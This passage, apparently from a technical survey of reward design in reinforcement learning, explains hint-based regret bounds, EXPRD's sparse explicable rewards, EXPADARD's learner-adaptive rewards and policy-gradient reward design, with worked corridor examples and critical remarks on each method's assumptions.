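Most of these results show that some reward is faster to learn from without measuring how much a rough hint helps. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound on regret that depends on the quality of the hint. Regret is the total amount by which the learner's return falls short of the best policy's over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps. The hint is a guess $\tilde V(s)$ at the optimal value $V^*(s)$ of each state, and its quality is a number $\beta \ge 1$ such that $V^*(s) \le \beta \tilde V(s)$ for every state.

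Their learner uses a modified version of UCBVI, an algorithm that estimates the transition probabilities by counting and plans with those estimates. It adds to each action a bonus that shrinks as the learner tries that action more often, so the learner explores systematically. The hint sets the size of the bonus, so that unpromising states attract less exploration, and caps the estimated value of every state at $\beta\tilde V(s)$.

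The cap lets the learner rule out actions. Suppose that in the corridor the guess equals $V^*$ but the learner trusts it only up to a factor $\beta$. The learner then believes that going left from state 3 is worth at most 0.9 × 0.729 × $\beta$ = 0.656$\beta$. Going right is worth 0.81, so the learner can rule out going left if $\beta$ is below 1.23. The bound on the number of tries this takes grows as $\beta^2/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the margin between the two values. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 1.2 cuts the margin from 0.154 to 0.023, which makes the bound about 66 times larger.

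Ruling out an action also rules out every state that the learner can reach only through it. The main part of the regret bound is then, up to logarithmic factors,

$$H\,\beta\,\tilde V^{\max}\sqrt{|S_{\text{remain}}|\,|A|\,T},$$

where $\tilde V^{\max}$ is the highest guess and $S_{\text{remain}}$ contains only the states that the hint does not rule out. The rest of the bound grows with the logarithm of $T$. Without a hint, the learner has to explore all of $S$, and $H$ replaces $\beta\tilde V^{\max}$.

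In simulated mazes, the learner with both changes had the lowest regret, usually followed by the one with only the cap. Values of $\beta$ of 1.2 and 1.5 made little difference. Very large values made learning worse, especially in corridors, where a bad guess on the only path to the goal does a lot of harm. Gupta and colleagues made each guess by multiplying the true $V^*$ by random factors, so the simulations show how much a hint of a given quality helps, but not how a teacher would get one. The learner can also choose $\beta$ itself by trying several values, and this worked about as well as knowing $\beta$ unless $\beta$ was large.

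In this setting, the learner uses the hint as a rough upper limit and relies on it less as it gains experience. This differs from reward design in the narrow sense, because the learner never receives the hint as reward. A learner that took the same numbers as ordinary rewards would not have this protection against inaccurate hints.

The gain also depends on the layout of the environment. It was large in a double corridor, where the agent starts in the middle and the hint rules out one side, and small in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. The five-state corridor is a single corridor, so a hint would help this learner little.

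## Designing sparse, readable rewards when the teacher knows the solution

A potential equal to $V^*$ makes learning close to trivial, but it attaches a reward to almost every state. In the corridor this means five penalties, which are easy to check by eye. In a grid of 49 squares with four actions each, it means as many as 196 numbers, and it is hard to tell what they encourage or whether one of them is wrong. In *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021) study how much of the speed a teacher can keep while giving most states no reward. Their method, EXPRD, can reward only a few states, and it searches for the most helpful reward that doesn't lead the learner away from the objective.

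### Who needs to read a reward

Readable rewards help people who learn from them directly, as in educational games, and Devidze adds that an instructor who understands the reward can see more easily where a student is going wrong. Engineers read rewards to find mistakes in them, particularly in robot tasks with several subgoals. Readable rewards can also help defend against reward poisoning, in which an attacker alters some of the rewards so that the learner adopts a policy the attacker chose. EXPRD's mathematics comes from such attacks. The attacker looks for the smallest change that makes a chosen policy optimal, while EXPRD also requires the chosen policy to be optimal but maximises learning speed instead of minimising the change.

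Readability is hard to put in a formula, so Devidze and colleagues use sparseness as a stand-in, counting the states in which at least one action has a non-zero reward. The corridor's objective reward has one such state, and the potential-based reward has five. A state counts only once, even if each of its actions has a different reward.

In Devidze's comparison, no existing method is readable, safe and fast all at once. A reward for the goal alone is readable and safe, hand-placed subgoal rewards are readable and fast, and potential-based rewards are safe and fast.

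### Keeping the best behaviour

The teacher in EXPRD knows the transition probabilities, the objective reward and its optimal action values. The objective reward is non-zero only in goal states. The teacher picks one or more optimal policies as targets, and for each target $\pi^\dagger$ the designed reward has to satisfy

$$Q^{\pi^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \;\ge\; Q^{\pi^\dagger}(s,a) + \delta^*(s)$$

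in every state $s$, for every action $a$ that is not optimal under the objective reward. The action values here are those of the target policy under the designed reward, which a second set of constraints ties together through the Bellman equation. The margin $\delta^*(s)$ is the smallest loss that a wrong action in $s$ causes under the objective reward. In the corridor, it runs from 0.066 in state 1 to 0.19 in state 5, so going left once must cost at least as much as it did before.

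EXPRD aims for invariance, also called weak invariance because potential-based shaping guarantees more. If two routes to the goal are equally good, the designed reward may favour one of them, whereas potential-based shaping would keep both optimal. Dropping that requirement lets EXPRD leave states without a reward.

The margins make the condition strict. Suppose no reward in the corridor may exceed 1 in size. A positive reward for going right from state 3 would then reduce the loss from stepping back from state 4, since the agent could collect the reward again, and this breaks the condition in state 4. A negative reward would reduce the loss from going left in state 2, which breaks the condition there. So the reward for "right" in state 3 must be exactly 0, and the designer can only penalise "left" in that state. Even bonuses below 0.171 for moving right from state 2, which leave the best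 policy unchanged, break the condition.

The condition can also be too weak when the objective reward has several optimal policies and the teacher uses only one as the target. Contrary to what Devidze and colleagues claim, the target policy may then not be optimal under the designed reward, and a policy that is optimal under the designed reward may not be optimal under the objective. Suppose an upper and a lower route lead from a fork to the goal in the same number of steps, and the target takes the upper one. The condition evaluates every wrong move as if the learner followed the upper route afterwards, so it may not rule out a large reward on the lower route. A learner close to the goal might then do best to walk back to the fork and collect that reward. The later paper *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* fixes this by stating the condition for all actions, including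 other optimal ones. The corridor has only one optimal policy, so the original condition is enough there.

### Scoring how soon a mistake shows

To compare the rewards that pass this test, EXPRD needs a measure of learning speed that an optimiser can work with. It starts from the $h$-step action value $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$, the discounted reward that an agent collects from step 0 to step $h$ if it takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. With $h=0$, this is just the reward for the action itself, so a horizon of $h$ corresponds to a planner of depth $h+1$ in the corridor tables. The $h$-step optimality gap is

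$$\delta_h^\pi(s,a) = Q_h^\pi(s,a_\pi) - Q_h^\pi(s,a),$$

where $a_\pi$ is the action that $\pi$ takes in $s$. The gap is how much worse $a$ looks to someone who can see $h$ steps ahead.

In the corridor under the objective reward, the gap for going left in state 2 comes from reaching the exit reward at step 5 instead of at step 3, when the learner would reach it by walking straight out.

| Horizon $h$ | Value of "right" | Value of "left" | Gap |
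|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.729 | 0 | 0.729 |
| 5 or more | 0.729 | 0.590 | 0.139 |

Up to $h=2$ the two actions look the same. At $h=3$ and $h=4$ only the right choice reaches the exit in time, so the mistake looks worse than it is. From $h=5$ on, the gap between the two actions has its true size.

The informativeness score adds up these gaps over a chosen set of horizons $\mathcal H$, all states and all wrong actions (and over the target policies, if there are several):

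$$I(R) = \sum_{h \in \mathcal H}\sum_{s}\sum_{a\ \text{wrong}} -\max\big(0,\ \delta^*_\infty(s,a) - \delta_h^{\pi^\dagger}(s,a)\big).$$

Here $\delta^*_\infty(s,a)$ is the true loss from the wrong action under the objective reward. The function inside the sum is a hinge loss, which subtracts the shortfall when a mistake looks smaller than it is and adds nothing when it looks larger, so the best possible score is 0. In state 2, "left" lowers the score by 0.139 at each horizon up to 2 and by nothing after that.

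A potential equal to $V^*$ always reaches a score of 0, because it applies the full loss for a wrong action immediately, which makes the gap the same at every horizon. The score is calculated as if the learner makes one mistake and then follows the target policy. Only the adaptive version of the method takes the learner's current behavior into account.

### Choosing the states

Suppose first that the set $\mathcal Z$ of states that may have a reward, in addition to the goal states, is already chosen. With the target policy fixed, every gap is a linear function of the rewards, as in the linear program that Sowerby and colleagues solve. The hinge loss makes the score concave (it never curves upwards), and all the constraints are linear, so standard software can find the best reward without getting stuck at a merely local optimum. A solution always exists because the objective reward satisfies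 the constraints.

Choosing $\mathcal Z$ is the difficult part. With 48 candidate states and a budget of $B=5$, there are about 1.7 million possible sets, each with its own concave program. EXPRD instead builds the set greedily, adding whichever state raises the score most at each step until it has $B$ states. This requires solving 230 programs. A teacher who already has an idea of which states matter can add a bonus for including them, with a weight $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0$ the choice is fully automatic, and as $\lambda$ grows, the choice increasingly follows the teacher's ranking.

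In the corridor, with rewards no larger than 1 and the horizons that the experiments use (1, 4, 8, 16 and 32), the objective reward scores −0.358. All of this comes from $h=1$, where the exit is out of sight from states 1 to 3. If EXPRD may add one state, it chooses state 1, which raises the score to −0.154. A penalty for everything the agent does there helps in state 2 as well, because someone looking one step beyond the move can see it coming. With a second state, the score reaches 0. States 2, 3 and 4 all work, and many numbers do; with state 3, one solution is:

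| State | Designed reward for "right" | Designed reward for "left" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

A depth-2 planner now walks straight out in 5 steps instead of 14. This reward scores as well as the best potential, with three rewarded states instead of five.

### What the guarantee covers

Greedy choice can go wrong when two states help only in combination. Devidze and colleagues prove a bound for a version of the score that subtracts a small penalty on the squared size of the rewards. Let $f$ be the improvement over the best reward that uses the goal states alone. Then

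$$f_{\text{greedy}} \ge \big(1 - e^{-c}\big)\, f_{\text{best}}, \qquad c = \kappa\,\frac{m}{M}\cdot\frac{d_{\text{new}}^2}{d_{\text{old}}^2 + d_{\text{new}}^2}.$$

If $c$ is 1, the greedy choice achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement, and if $c$ is 0.1, at least about 10%. The numbers $m$ and $M$ are lower and upper bounds on the score's curvature. The number $d_{\text{new}}$ is the score's smallest steepness with respect to the reward in any state that has none yet, and $d_{\text{old}}$ is the greatest steepness remaining in the states that have one. The number $\kappa$ measures how far the reward in a new state can move, in either direction and for all actions at once, before it breaks a constraint.

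These assumptions are demanding. The hinge loss has a corner, where no finite $M$ bounds the curvature, so the theorem strictly applies only to a smoother loss. If a single unrewarded state would add nothing to the score, $d_{\text{new}}$ is 0 and the bound gives no guarantee. The corridor also fails the assumption on $\kappa$. Raising both rewards in state 3 by any amount breaks the condition in state 4, and lowering them breaks it in state 2, so $\kappa=0$. $\kappa$ is probably also 0 in the grid experiment below, where the goal reward is also the largest reward allowed. The support for the greedy choice therefore comes from experiments.

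### Four rooms

The first test, ROOM, is a 7 × 7 grid in which walls form four rooms with narrow openings. The goal is in the top right corner, and moving right from it gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. One move in ten goes wrong at random, and $\gamma=0.95$. The learner is a Q-learner with a step size of 0.5 that explores 10% of the time, and episodes last at most 50 steps. It trains on the designed reward, while the objective reward measures its performance, averaged over 40 runs. EXPRD uses one target policy.

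For comparison, Devidze and colleagues built a reward by hand. They ranked the states by apparent importance, with the four openings first and the centres of the rooms next, and took the top five. In those states, the reward was +1 for a correct action and −1 for any other. They also solved the task under this reward and used the resulting values as a potential. The table comes from Devidze's thesis, which averages the informativeness score over states and horizons instead of summing it.

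| Designed reward | Rewarded states | Score | Episodes to 25% | Episodes to 75% | Episodes to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective reward | 1 | −0.156 | 1,688 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Hand-made, 5 states | 6 | −0.112 | 1,010 | never | never |
| EXPRD, same 5 states | 6 | −0.107 | 49 | 773 | 14,252 |
| EXPRD, chooses 3 states | 4 | −0.084 | 177 | 474 | 1,514 |
| EXPRD, chooses 5 states | 6 | −0.071 | 37 | 280 | 822 |
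| EXPRD, all states | 49 | 0 | 9 | 48 | 90 |
| Potential from hand-made reward | 49 | −0.080 | 35 | 79 | 146 |
| Potential $V^*$ | 49 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 15 |

The hand-made reward has the bicycle problem. Ignoring random moves, an agent that forever steps through an opening for +1 and back for nothing gets a return of $1/(1-0.95^2) \approx 10.3$, which is more than the goal is worth. In at least one state, the best policy under this reward makes a move that loses 4.8 under the objective reward. EXPRD assigned the same five states rewards that avoid this problem, and the learner eventually learned the task, though in the last stretch it was not much faster than with the objective reward.

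Learning was much faster when EXPRD chose the states itself. Its choices included the openings between the rooms, without any hint that they mattered. With five states, the learner needed 25 times fewer episodes to reach 95% than with the objective reward. Keeping the reward to six states still made learning about 55 times slower than with the $V^*$ potential, which needed 15 episodes against 822 in the same column.

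Devidze calls the score a useful indicator of learning speed, which is fair as a rough description, but it doesn't always rank rewards correctly. The potential from the hand-made reward has a lower score than EXPRD's choice of five states but took less than a fifth as many episodes to reach 95%. The two rewards with a perfect score differ in learning speed by a factor of six. None of the EXPRD rewards violated weak invariance when Devidze checked them, despite the gap in the condition.

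### A line with a key

When the state space is large, the concave program becomes too big to solve, because it has a variable for every state-action pair and constraints for each pair at every horizon. EXPRD therefore groups similar states, averages the transitions and objective rewards within each group, designs a reward for this smaller task, and gives every state the reward of its group.

In the test environment, LINEK, the agent moves along a line from 0 to 1 in steps of about 0.075. It has to pick up a key between 0.1 and 0.2 and then reach the region from 0.9 to 1, where moving right gives a reward of 10. Dividing the line into 20 segments of length 0.05, each with and without the key, gives 40 groups of states. The Q-learner trained on the designed reward divides the line more finely.

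The learner did not learn the task at all with the objective reward. It learned much faster with all three designed rewards: the potential from the grouped task, EXPRD with a budget of five groups, and EXPRD with all 40. The budget of five produced a reward that a person might well have written, with a large positive number for picking up the key at its location. The test did not include a hand-made reward.

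Devidze also proves that a policy that is optimal under such a reward loses at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon_R}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^3}$$

by the objective reward, where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_T$ measure how much the rewards and the transitions differ within a group. With the numbers of this test, the second term is $38{,}000\,\epsilon_T$, and $\epsilon_T$ is large. From 0.30 a step to the right lands in the segment that starts at 0.35, and from 0.34, in the same group, it lands in the next one. That puts $\epsilon_T$ close to its maximum of 2, and the bound comes to more than 60,000 for a task in which no policy can earn more than 10. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the method worked here.

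### Why not simply demonstrate the solution?

A teacher that runs EXPRD has already computed an optimal policy, and if the learner is a program, the teacher could give it that policy directly. In ROOM, the policy is a table with one action for each of 49 states. Copying it takes no training, while learning with the best sparse reward takes 822 episodes. Neither experiment includes a learner that copies or imitates the teacher, so they compare rewards only with one another and leave open whether a reward is a good way to pass on a known solution. For the line with the key, the proof of the bound above first shows that the policy for the grouped task satisfies the same bound when applied directly to the line, so handing over that policy would give the same guarantee.

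EXPRD needs the transition probabilities for the learner's own actions, and a teacher who has those can work out what the learner should do. A common argument for rewards, that a learner with a different body may be unable to copy the teacher's movements, therefore gives little reason to use EXPRD.

A learner taught through rewards might also end up better than an imperfect teacher. Devidze and colleagues note that a teacher with approximate action values can use them in the constraints. But the designed reward must then favour whatever the teacher believes is best, including its mistakes, so the learner ends up with the policy it would have learned by imitation. A potential built from the same approximate values would keep the true best policy optimal.

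The remaining case for reward design is a learner whose policy nobody can set directly, which mostly means a person. A demonstration shows a beginner one good route but is of limited use once they stray from it, whereas a reward responds to what they actually do. Sparse rewards lose part of this advantage, because a beginner who strays in ROOM will usually be in one of the 43 states that give no reward. People can also watch a demonstration first and practise with rewards afterwards. The EXPRD experiments don't compare the two methods, though the same research group has published separately on teaching by demonstration.

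### Do people find sparse rewards easier to read?

The method is mainly useful for human learners, but Devidze's thesis tested it only on reinforcement learning agents. As future work, the thesis proposes studies in which people train on, for example, a surgery simulator, some with readable rewards and others with ordinary dense or goal-only rewards. Readable rewards may help people learn, and sparse rewards may be readable, but the thesis describes both ideas as hypotheses.

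The second assumption is doubtful, at least for learners. A person playing a game never sees the table of rewards. They see one reward after each move, so the number of rewarded states affects only how often that reward is nonzero. In the corridor, the dense $V^*$ reward gives zero for a correct move and a penalty proportional to the damage for a wrong one, which seems like very clear feedback. The sparse solution in the table above penalises both moves in state 1. A program compares −0.2 with −0.5 and learns to go right, but a person who goes right and loses points will probably conclude that it was a mistake. EXPRD's constraints allow this because they restrict the differences between actions, not the sign of the reward for the correct one.

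The case for sparse rewards is stronger for engineers looking for errors, because they have only a short list of rewarded states to check. But they can't tell from sparsity whether the numbers are safe, since the harmless bonus of 0.17 for moving right from state 2 and the harmful one of 0.18 are equally sparse. Sparsity also helps someone checking for tampering notice a reward added to a state that should have none, but they would have to solve the task again to detect a changed number in one of the six rewarded states.

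Sparseness is only one way to make a reward readable. Devidze also works with rewards structured as small decision trees, and suggests rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as that a robot must charge its battery before it reaches the goal. Such a rule can fit in one sentence and still apply in many states, so it would seem hard to read if we judged readability by the number of rewarded states.

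## Adapting the reward to the learner's current policy

EXPRD fixes one reward before training and scores it as if the learner makes a single mistake and then follows the target policy. But learners make different mistakes at different stages. In the corridor, a penalty for going left in state 1 helps a beginner, who spends much time there. It barely helps a learner that already goes right in state 1 but wavers in state 3. A teacher who can reward only a few states should choose different states for these two learners.

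*Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* presents EXPADARD, a method in which the teacher revises the reward in each round of training. The teacher computes the reward that should most improve the learner's current policy, and the learner updates its policy using that reward.

The teacher knows as much about the task as in EXPRD, including the objective reward $\bar R$ and a target policy $\pi^T$. It chooses the designed reward $R$ under two kinds of constraint. The invariance constraints tighten EXPRD's condition on wrong actions. They use the advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which measures how much better it is to take action $a$ once than to follow $\pi$ throughout. If the target is optimal, the advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. For every state and action, the designed reward must satisfy

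$$A^{T}_{R}(s,a) \le A^{T}_{\bar R}(s,a),$$

so each wrong action must cost at least as much as it does under the objective reward. The structural constraints restrict the form of the reward to keep it readable, for example by allowing only one number per action for a whole region of a grid.

### Scoring a reward by the policy it produces

The most direct way to score a reward is to let the learner train on it for one update and judge the resulting policy:

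$$I_L(R) = J\big(L(\pi^L,R)\big), \qquad J(\pi) = \sum_s \mu^T(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A^T_{\bar R}(s,a).$$

Here $\pi^L$ is the learner's current policy, $L(\pi^L,R)$ is its policy after one update on $R$, and $\mu^T(s)$ is the discounted number of times the target policy visits state $s$. If the target is optimal, $J$ is 0 for a learner that makes no mistakes in the states the target visits, and negative otherwise. Mistakes in states the target never visits do not affect $J$.

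This form is called bilevel because the search for a reward contains the learner's own search for a better policy. To use it, the teacher would have to run the learner's algorithm for every candidate reward. The paper avoids this by assuming a policy-gradient learner with a table of preference scores, for which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its score. The learner takes one step of size $\alpha$ and judges actions by their rewards over the next $h$ steps. The step changes the preference for action $a$ in state $s$ by

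$$\alpha\,\mu^L(s)\,\pi^L(a\mid s)\,A^L_{R,h}(s,a).$$

The preference rises if the action earns more designed reward than the learner's average in that state, and it moves further if the learner visits the state and takes the action often. The teacher also needs to know how much a small rise in this preference improves $J$, which is

$$\mu^T(s)\,\pi^L(a\mid s)\,\big[A^T_{\bar R}(s,a) - \bar A(s)\big], \qquad \bar A(s) = \sum_b \pi^L(b\mid s)\,A^T_{\bar R}(s,b).$$

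If the step is small, this rate of improvement is about the same after the update as before it. The total improvement is then the sum of the products of the two expressions. Leaving out $\alpha$ gives the learner-aware score:

$$I_h(R) = \sum_s \mu^L(s)\,\mu^T(s)\sum_a \pi^L(a\mid s)^2\,\big[A^T_{\bar R}(s,a)-\bar A(s)\big]\,A^L_{R,h}(s,a).$$

A reward scores well if it gives higher values to actions that are better than the learner's current average behavior. The experiments use the simplest version, in which only the immediate reward counts and $A^L_{R,h}(s,a)$ becomes $R(s,a)$ minus the learner's average reward in $s$. (The paper calls this $h=1$, although its definition of the $h$-step value counts from 0, which would make it $h=0$.) The score and the constraints are linear in the reward, so standard software can find the best reward quickly.

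### The score in the corridor

With two actions, the formula simplifies. If the learner goes right in state $s$ with probability $p$, and going left loses $\Delta$ under the objective reward, the state contributes

$$2\,\mu^T(s)\,\mu^L(s)\,\Delta\;p^2(1-p)^2\,\big[R(s,\text{right})-R(s,\text{left})\big].$$

The table shows how much the score rises, in thousandths, when the teacher adds a penalty of 1 for going left in one state. Each learner starts in state 1 and chooses by coin toss except where stated.

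| Penalty for "left" in | Beginner, coin toss everywhere | Goes right 90% of the time in states 1 and 2 | Goes left 90% of the time in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 30 | 1 | 37 |
| State 2 | 35 | 4 | 51 |
| State 3 | 21 | 35 | 3 |
| State 4 | 12 | 20 | 3 |
| State 5 | 5 | 9 | 1 |

A teacher who can penalise only one state should choose state 2 for the beginner and state 3 once the learner has mostly mastered the first two.

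The last column shows a weakness of the score. This learner has a bad habit in state 3 and needs help there, but a penalty in state 3 scores only 3, against 21 for the beginner. The factor $p(1-p)$ enters the score twice because a strong habit makes the update smaller and also reduces how much an update of a given size changes the learner's probabilities. The score measures only the effect of one small step, and the first steps against a habit achieve little. The teacher would therefore turn to state 3 only after the learner had nearly mastered states 1 and 2.

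If the only constraint is a limit on the size of each reward, the teacher doesn't need to adapt the reward in the corridor. Giving "right" the maximum reward and "left" the minimum in every state produces the highest score, whatever the learner's policy. Adapting helps when constraints force the teacher to choose between states, or when a state has more than two actions.

### Ruling out actions in rounds

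The appendix of Devidze's thesis gives a worked example with a single state and several actions. The learner takes the action with the highest immediate reward and breaks ties at random, and the teacher may choose any rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. Suppose $R_{\max}=1$ and there are four actions, which lose 0, 1, 3 and 12 under the objective reward.

| Round | Losses of the actions the learner still takes | Average loss | Action the teacher newly penalises |
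|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 3, 12 | 4 | the one that loses 12 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 3 | 1.33 | the one that loses 3 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | the one that loses 1 |

When the learner picks evenly among several actions, the best-scoring reward is −1 for each action worse than the learner's average and +1 for the rest. In round 1, the actions that lose 1 and 3 are better than the average, so the teacher rewards them. Once the learner drops the worst action, the average improves and the next-worst action falls below it. If the losses were 0, 1, 2 and 3, the learner would drop two actions in the first round and the teacher would finish in two rounds. In the worst case, the learner drops one action per round, and the same process runs in every state at once. Devidze's theorem therefore bounds the number of rounds by a multiple of the number of actions, regardless of the number of states.

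The teacher takes several rounds to rule out the bad actions because its score was derived for a gradual learner and measures the gain from a small step. In round 1, a reward that penalises all three bad actions scores half as much as one that penalises only the worst. But this learner doesn't take small steps, and would switch to the best action immediately if the teacher penalised all three. A teacher who used the bilevel form for this learner would need one round.

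The proof also works only if the teacher keeps old penalties in place, which the score doesn't require. An action that the learner never takes adds nothing to the score, whatever its reward, and the formula in the proof breaks this tie by giving +1. In round 2, a teacher who followed the formula literally would bring back the action that loses 12. The learner would then alternate forever between choosing among the losses 0, 1 and 3 and choosing among 0, 1 and 12.

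The theorem doesn't require an optimal target policy. The learner ends up with the actions that have the highest advantage over the target, so it can do better than its teacher. If the target policy wrongly goes left in state 3 of the corridor, the teacher's own values still show that going right once and then following the policy leads to the exit. The teacher would reward "right" there, whereas a learner that copied the policy would copy the mistake. (The teacher could also correct its own policy in the same way, without a learner.)

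### Two navigation tasks

The experiments use new versions of ROOM, the grid of four rooms, and LINEK, the line with a key. In ROOM, one move in twenty goes wrong at random and episodes last at most 30 steps. The teacher sets one number per action for each of nine 3 × 3 blocks of squares and for the goal square, so the reward consists of 40 numbers. The learner uses REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, with a table of preferences.

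The paper compares the adaptive reward with three fixed ones: the objective reward, a reward that satisfies the constraints without maximising any score, and EXPRD's reward. In learning curves averaged over 40 runs, a learner that began with random moves reached the best behaviour much faster with the adaptive reward than with any of the fixed ones.

The second test used five learners with different starting policies, which gave suboptimal actions a probability of 0.5 at some of the openings between rooms. Adapting the reward had a larger advantage in this test. The adaptive teacher designed rewards for each learner separately, while each fixed reward was the same for all five.

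In LINEK, the reward is a small decision tree that tests conditions such as whether the agent has the key. The tree sorts the states into five sets, and there are three actions, so the reward consists of 15 numbers, one for each pair of set and action. The learners in the group had a 0.7 probability of choosing suboptimal actions in various states. Over 30 runs, the adaptive reward again beat the fixed ones, both for a single learner and for the group.

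EXPRD and EXPADARD differ in their scores as well as in whether the reward adapts. EXPRD's score stops rising once a mistake looks as bad as it really is. EXPADARD's learner-aware score is linear, so it keeps rising as the differences between rewards grow, until a constraint limits them. The paper notes that EXPADARD quickly assigned rewards of high magnitude. For a policy-gradient learner, multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying the step size by ten, so some of the extra speed may come from larger steps. The paper doesn't test a reward that maximises the new score for the starting policy and then stays fixed, which would have separated the effect of adapting the reward from the effect of changing the score.

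### What the teacher has to observe

The teacher needs to know the probability of each action in each state and the number of visits to each state. It can read the policy directly from a program like those in the experiments, but it would have to estimate a person's policy from their behaviour. If a state has two actions with roughly equal probabilities, estimating them with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 25 visits, and the learner's policy may have changed by then.

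The experiments suggest that the teacher doesn't need to update the reward often. The learner updated its policy every 2 episodes and the teacher updated the reward every 5. Devidze also tried updating the reward every 100 and every 1,000 episodes, which made the results less variable without affecting overall performance. Training in ROOM ran to at least 200,000 episodes, so even a teacher that updated every 1,000 episodes revised the reward at least 200 times.

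If the teacher misjudges the learner's policy, learning slows down but the best policy stays the same, because the invariance constraints don't depend on the learner. For example, if the teacher in the corridor mistakes the learner in the second column of the table for a beginner, it puts its one penalty in state 2, where the penalty is worth 4, instead of state 3, where it would be worth 35.

Assuming the wrong learning algorithm can do more damage. The paper says the score doesn't require knowledge of the learning algorithm, but the score's derivation assumes a policy-gradient learner. In the corridor, a reward of −1 per step satisfies the invariance constraints but scores 0, because it is the same for both actions. The objective reward scores 0.005 for the beginner. But the greedy Q-learner that starts at 0 and breaks ties by going left escapes the corridor only with the −1 reward, so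 the score ranks the two rewards in the wrong order for that learner.

Devidze adds that changing rewards could make learning unstable and that there is little theory about when this happens. For this reason, the learner in the experiments updates more often than the reward. The same question arises outside EXPADARD because, according to Bahrpeyma, some systems that train on people's preferences or on guidance from large pretrained models also update the source of guidance as the learner's behaviour changes.

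### Later work on learner-aware rewards

Some methods need to know much less about the learner. *Reward-Aware Trajectory Shaping for Few-step Visual Generation* (2026) trains a student image generator that works in a few steps, with guidance from a teacher that takes many. The strength of the guidance depends only on how the two score on a measure of people's preferences. The weight is close to 1 when the teacher scores much higher, 1/2 when they are equal, and close to 0 when the student is well ahead, so a weaker teacher doesn't hold the student back. The guidance is an extra term in the training objective rather than a reward for each action.

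*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) studies a teacher, called the mediator, that doesn't know exactly how its learners learn. The mediator adds rewards to a game to change how the players behave. Its teaching problem is itself a Markov decision process, in which the state is the players' current policy and the action is the extra reward. The mediator can therefore plan several rounds ahead and work on a habit like the one in state 3, even if the benefit comes only later. Its strategy can also depend on how the players responded earlier, which helps when several learning rules are possible.

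The method assumes that the true learning rule is among the ones the mediator considers, and that the next policy depends only on the current policy and the rewards. A Q-learner violates the second assumption, because two Q-learners with the same policy can have different value estimates and respond differently to the same reward. The extra rewards also can't be negative, so in the corridor the mediator couldn't penalize going left.

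Learners may also have their own preferences. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) studies mean-field games, which model large populations in which each agent responds to the population's average behaviour. The agents already have a reward that the mediator doesn't know, so the mediator must steer them to explore before it can estimate that reward. The paper bounds how far the agents end up from the desired behaviour and how much reward the mediator gives them, and the estimation error adds a term to each bound. EXPADARD assumes that the learner pursues only the designed reward, which is true of a program but rarely of a person playing an educational game.

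## Finding good rewards without knowing the solution

EXPRD and EXPADARD need a teacher who has solved the task, or at least has a policy good enough to serve as a target. For most tasks, nobody has such a policy. The teacher can still judge a designed reward by training the learner on it and measuring the learner's performance on the objective reward. Some methods adjust the designed reward slightly after each update of the learner's policy within a single training run. Others train a learner from start to finish on every candidate reward and keep the candidates that worked best.

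### How a change in the reward reaches the objective

Let $\phi$ stand for the adjustable numbers in the designed reward and $\theta$ for the parameters of the learner's policy. Adjusting the reward during training means solving

$$\max_\phi\ J\big(\theta(\phi)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\phi) = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_\phi(\theta).$$

Here $J$ is the expected return under the objective reward and $J_\phi$ the expected return under the designed reward. This is a bilevel problem, like the one behind EXPADARD, and the chain rule splits its gradient into two factors:

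$$\frac{dJ}{d\phi} = \frac{dJ}{d\theta}\cdot\frac{d\theta}{d\phi}.$$

The factor $d\theta/d\phi$ is the change in the learner's updated policy per unit change in the reward, and a program can calculate it from the learner's update rule. The factor $dJ/d\theta$ is the ordinary policy gradient for the objective reward, which the learner can estimate from its own episodes. Neither calculation requires knowing the best policy.

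The beginner in the corridor starts in state 1 and chooses left or right by coin toss in every state. Let $\phi$ be a penalty for going left in one state $s$. If the learner's update counts only immediate rewards, the product of the two factors is $\mu(s)^2A(s)/4$ times the step size, where $\mu(s)$ is the discounted number of visits to $s$ and $A(s)$ is the advantage of going right once in $s$ over the learner's average return from there.

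| Penalty for "left" in | Discounted visits | Advantage of "right" | Gain in objective return, in thousandths |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 3.68 | 0.017 | 59 |
| State 2 | 2.27 | 0.056 | 72 |
| State 3 | 1.37 | 0.107 | 50 |
| State 4 | 0.77 | 0.182 | 27 |
| State 5 | 0.35 | 0.297 | 9 |

EXPADARD's expert teacher ranks the five states in the same order for this learner. The learner's own values can replace the expert's values here because going right has a higher value than the learner's average in every state, even though that average is low.

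But the learner has to estimate these values, and it can't until it has earned some objective reward. If episodes ended after 5 steps, the beginner would get out only by going right five times in a row, which happens once in 32 episodes. After any other episode, every return is 0, so the estimated gradient is 0 and the reward doesn't change. In a corridor of 20 states with 20 steps per episode, the learner would get out about once in a million episodes.

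### A planner that revises its own reward

Sorg and colleagues built policy gradient for reward design (PGRD) in 2010 to replace their own exhaustive searches. They describe it as the first algorithm to improve a reward function during a single agent's lifetime. The agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead and picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of a constant times its score. PGRD learns only the reward's parameters, and the agent acts by planning with that reward rather than storing a separate policy.

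The gradient therefore has to pass through the planner. Sorg and colleagues adapt a theorem by Neu and Szepesvári, which gives the sensitivity of a planner's score to the reward parameters as

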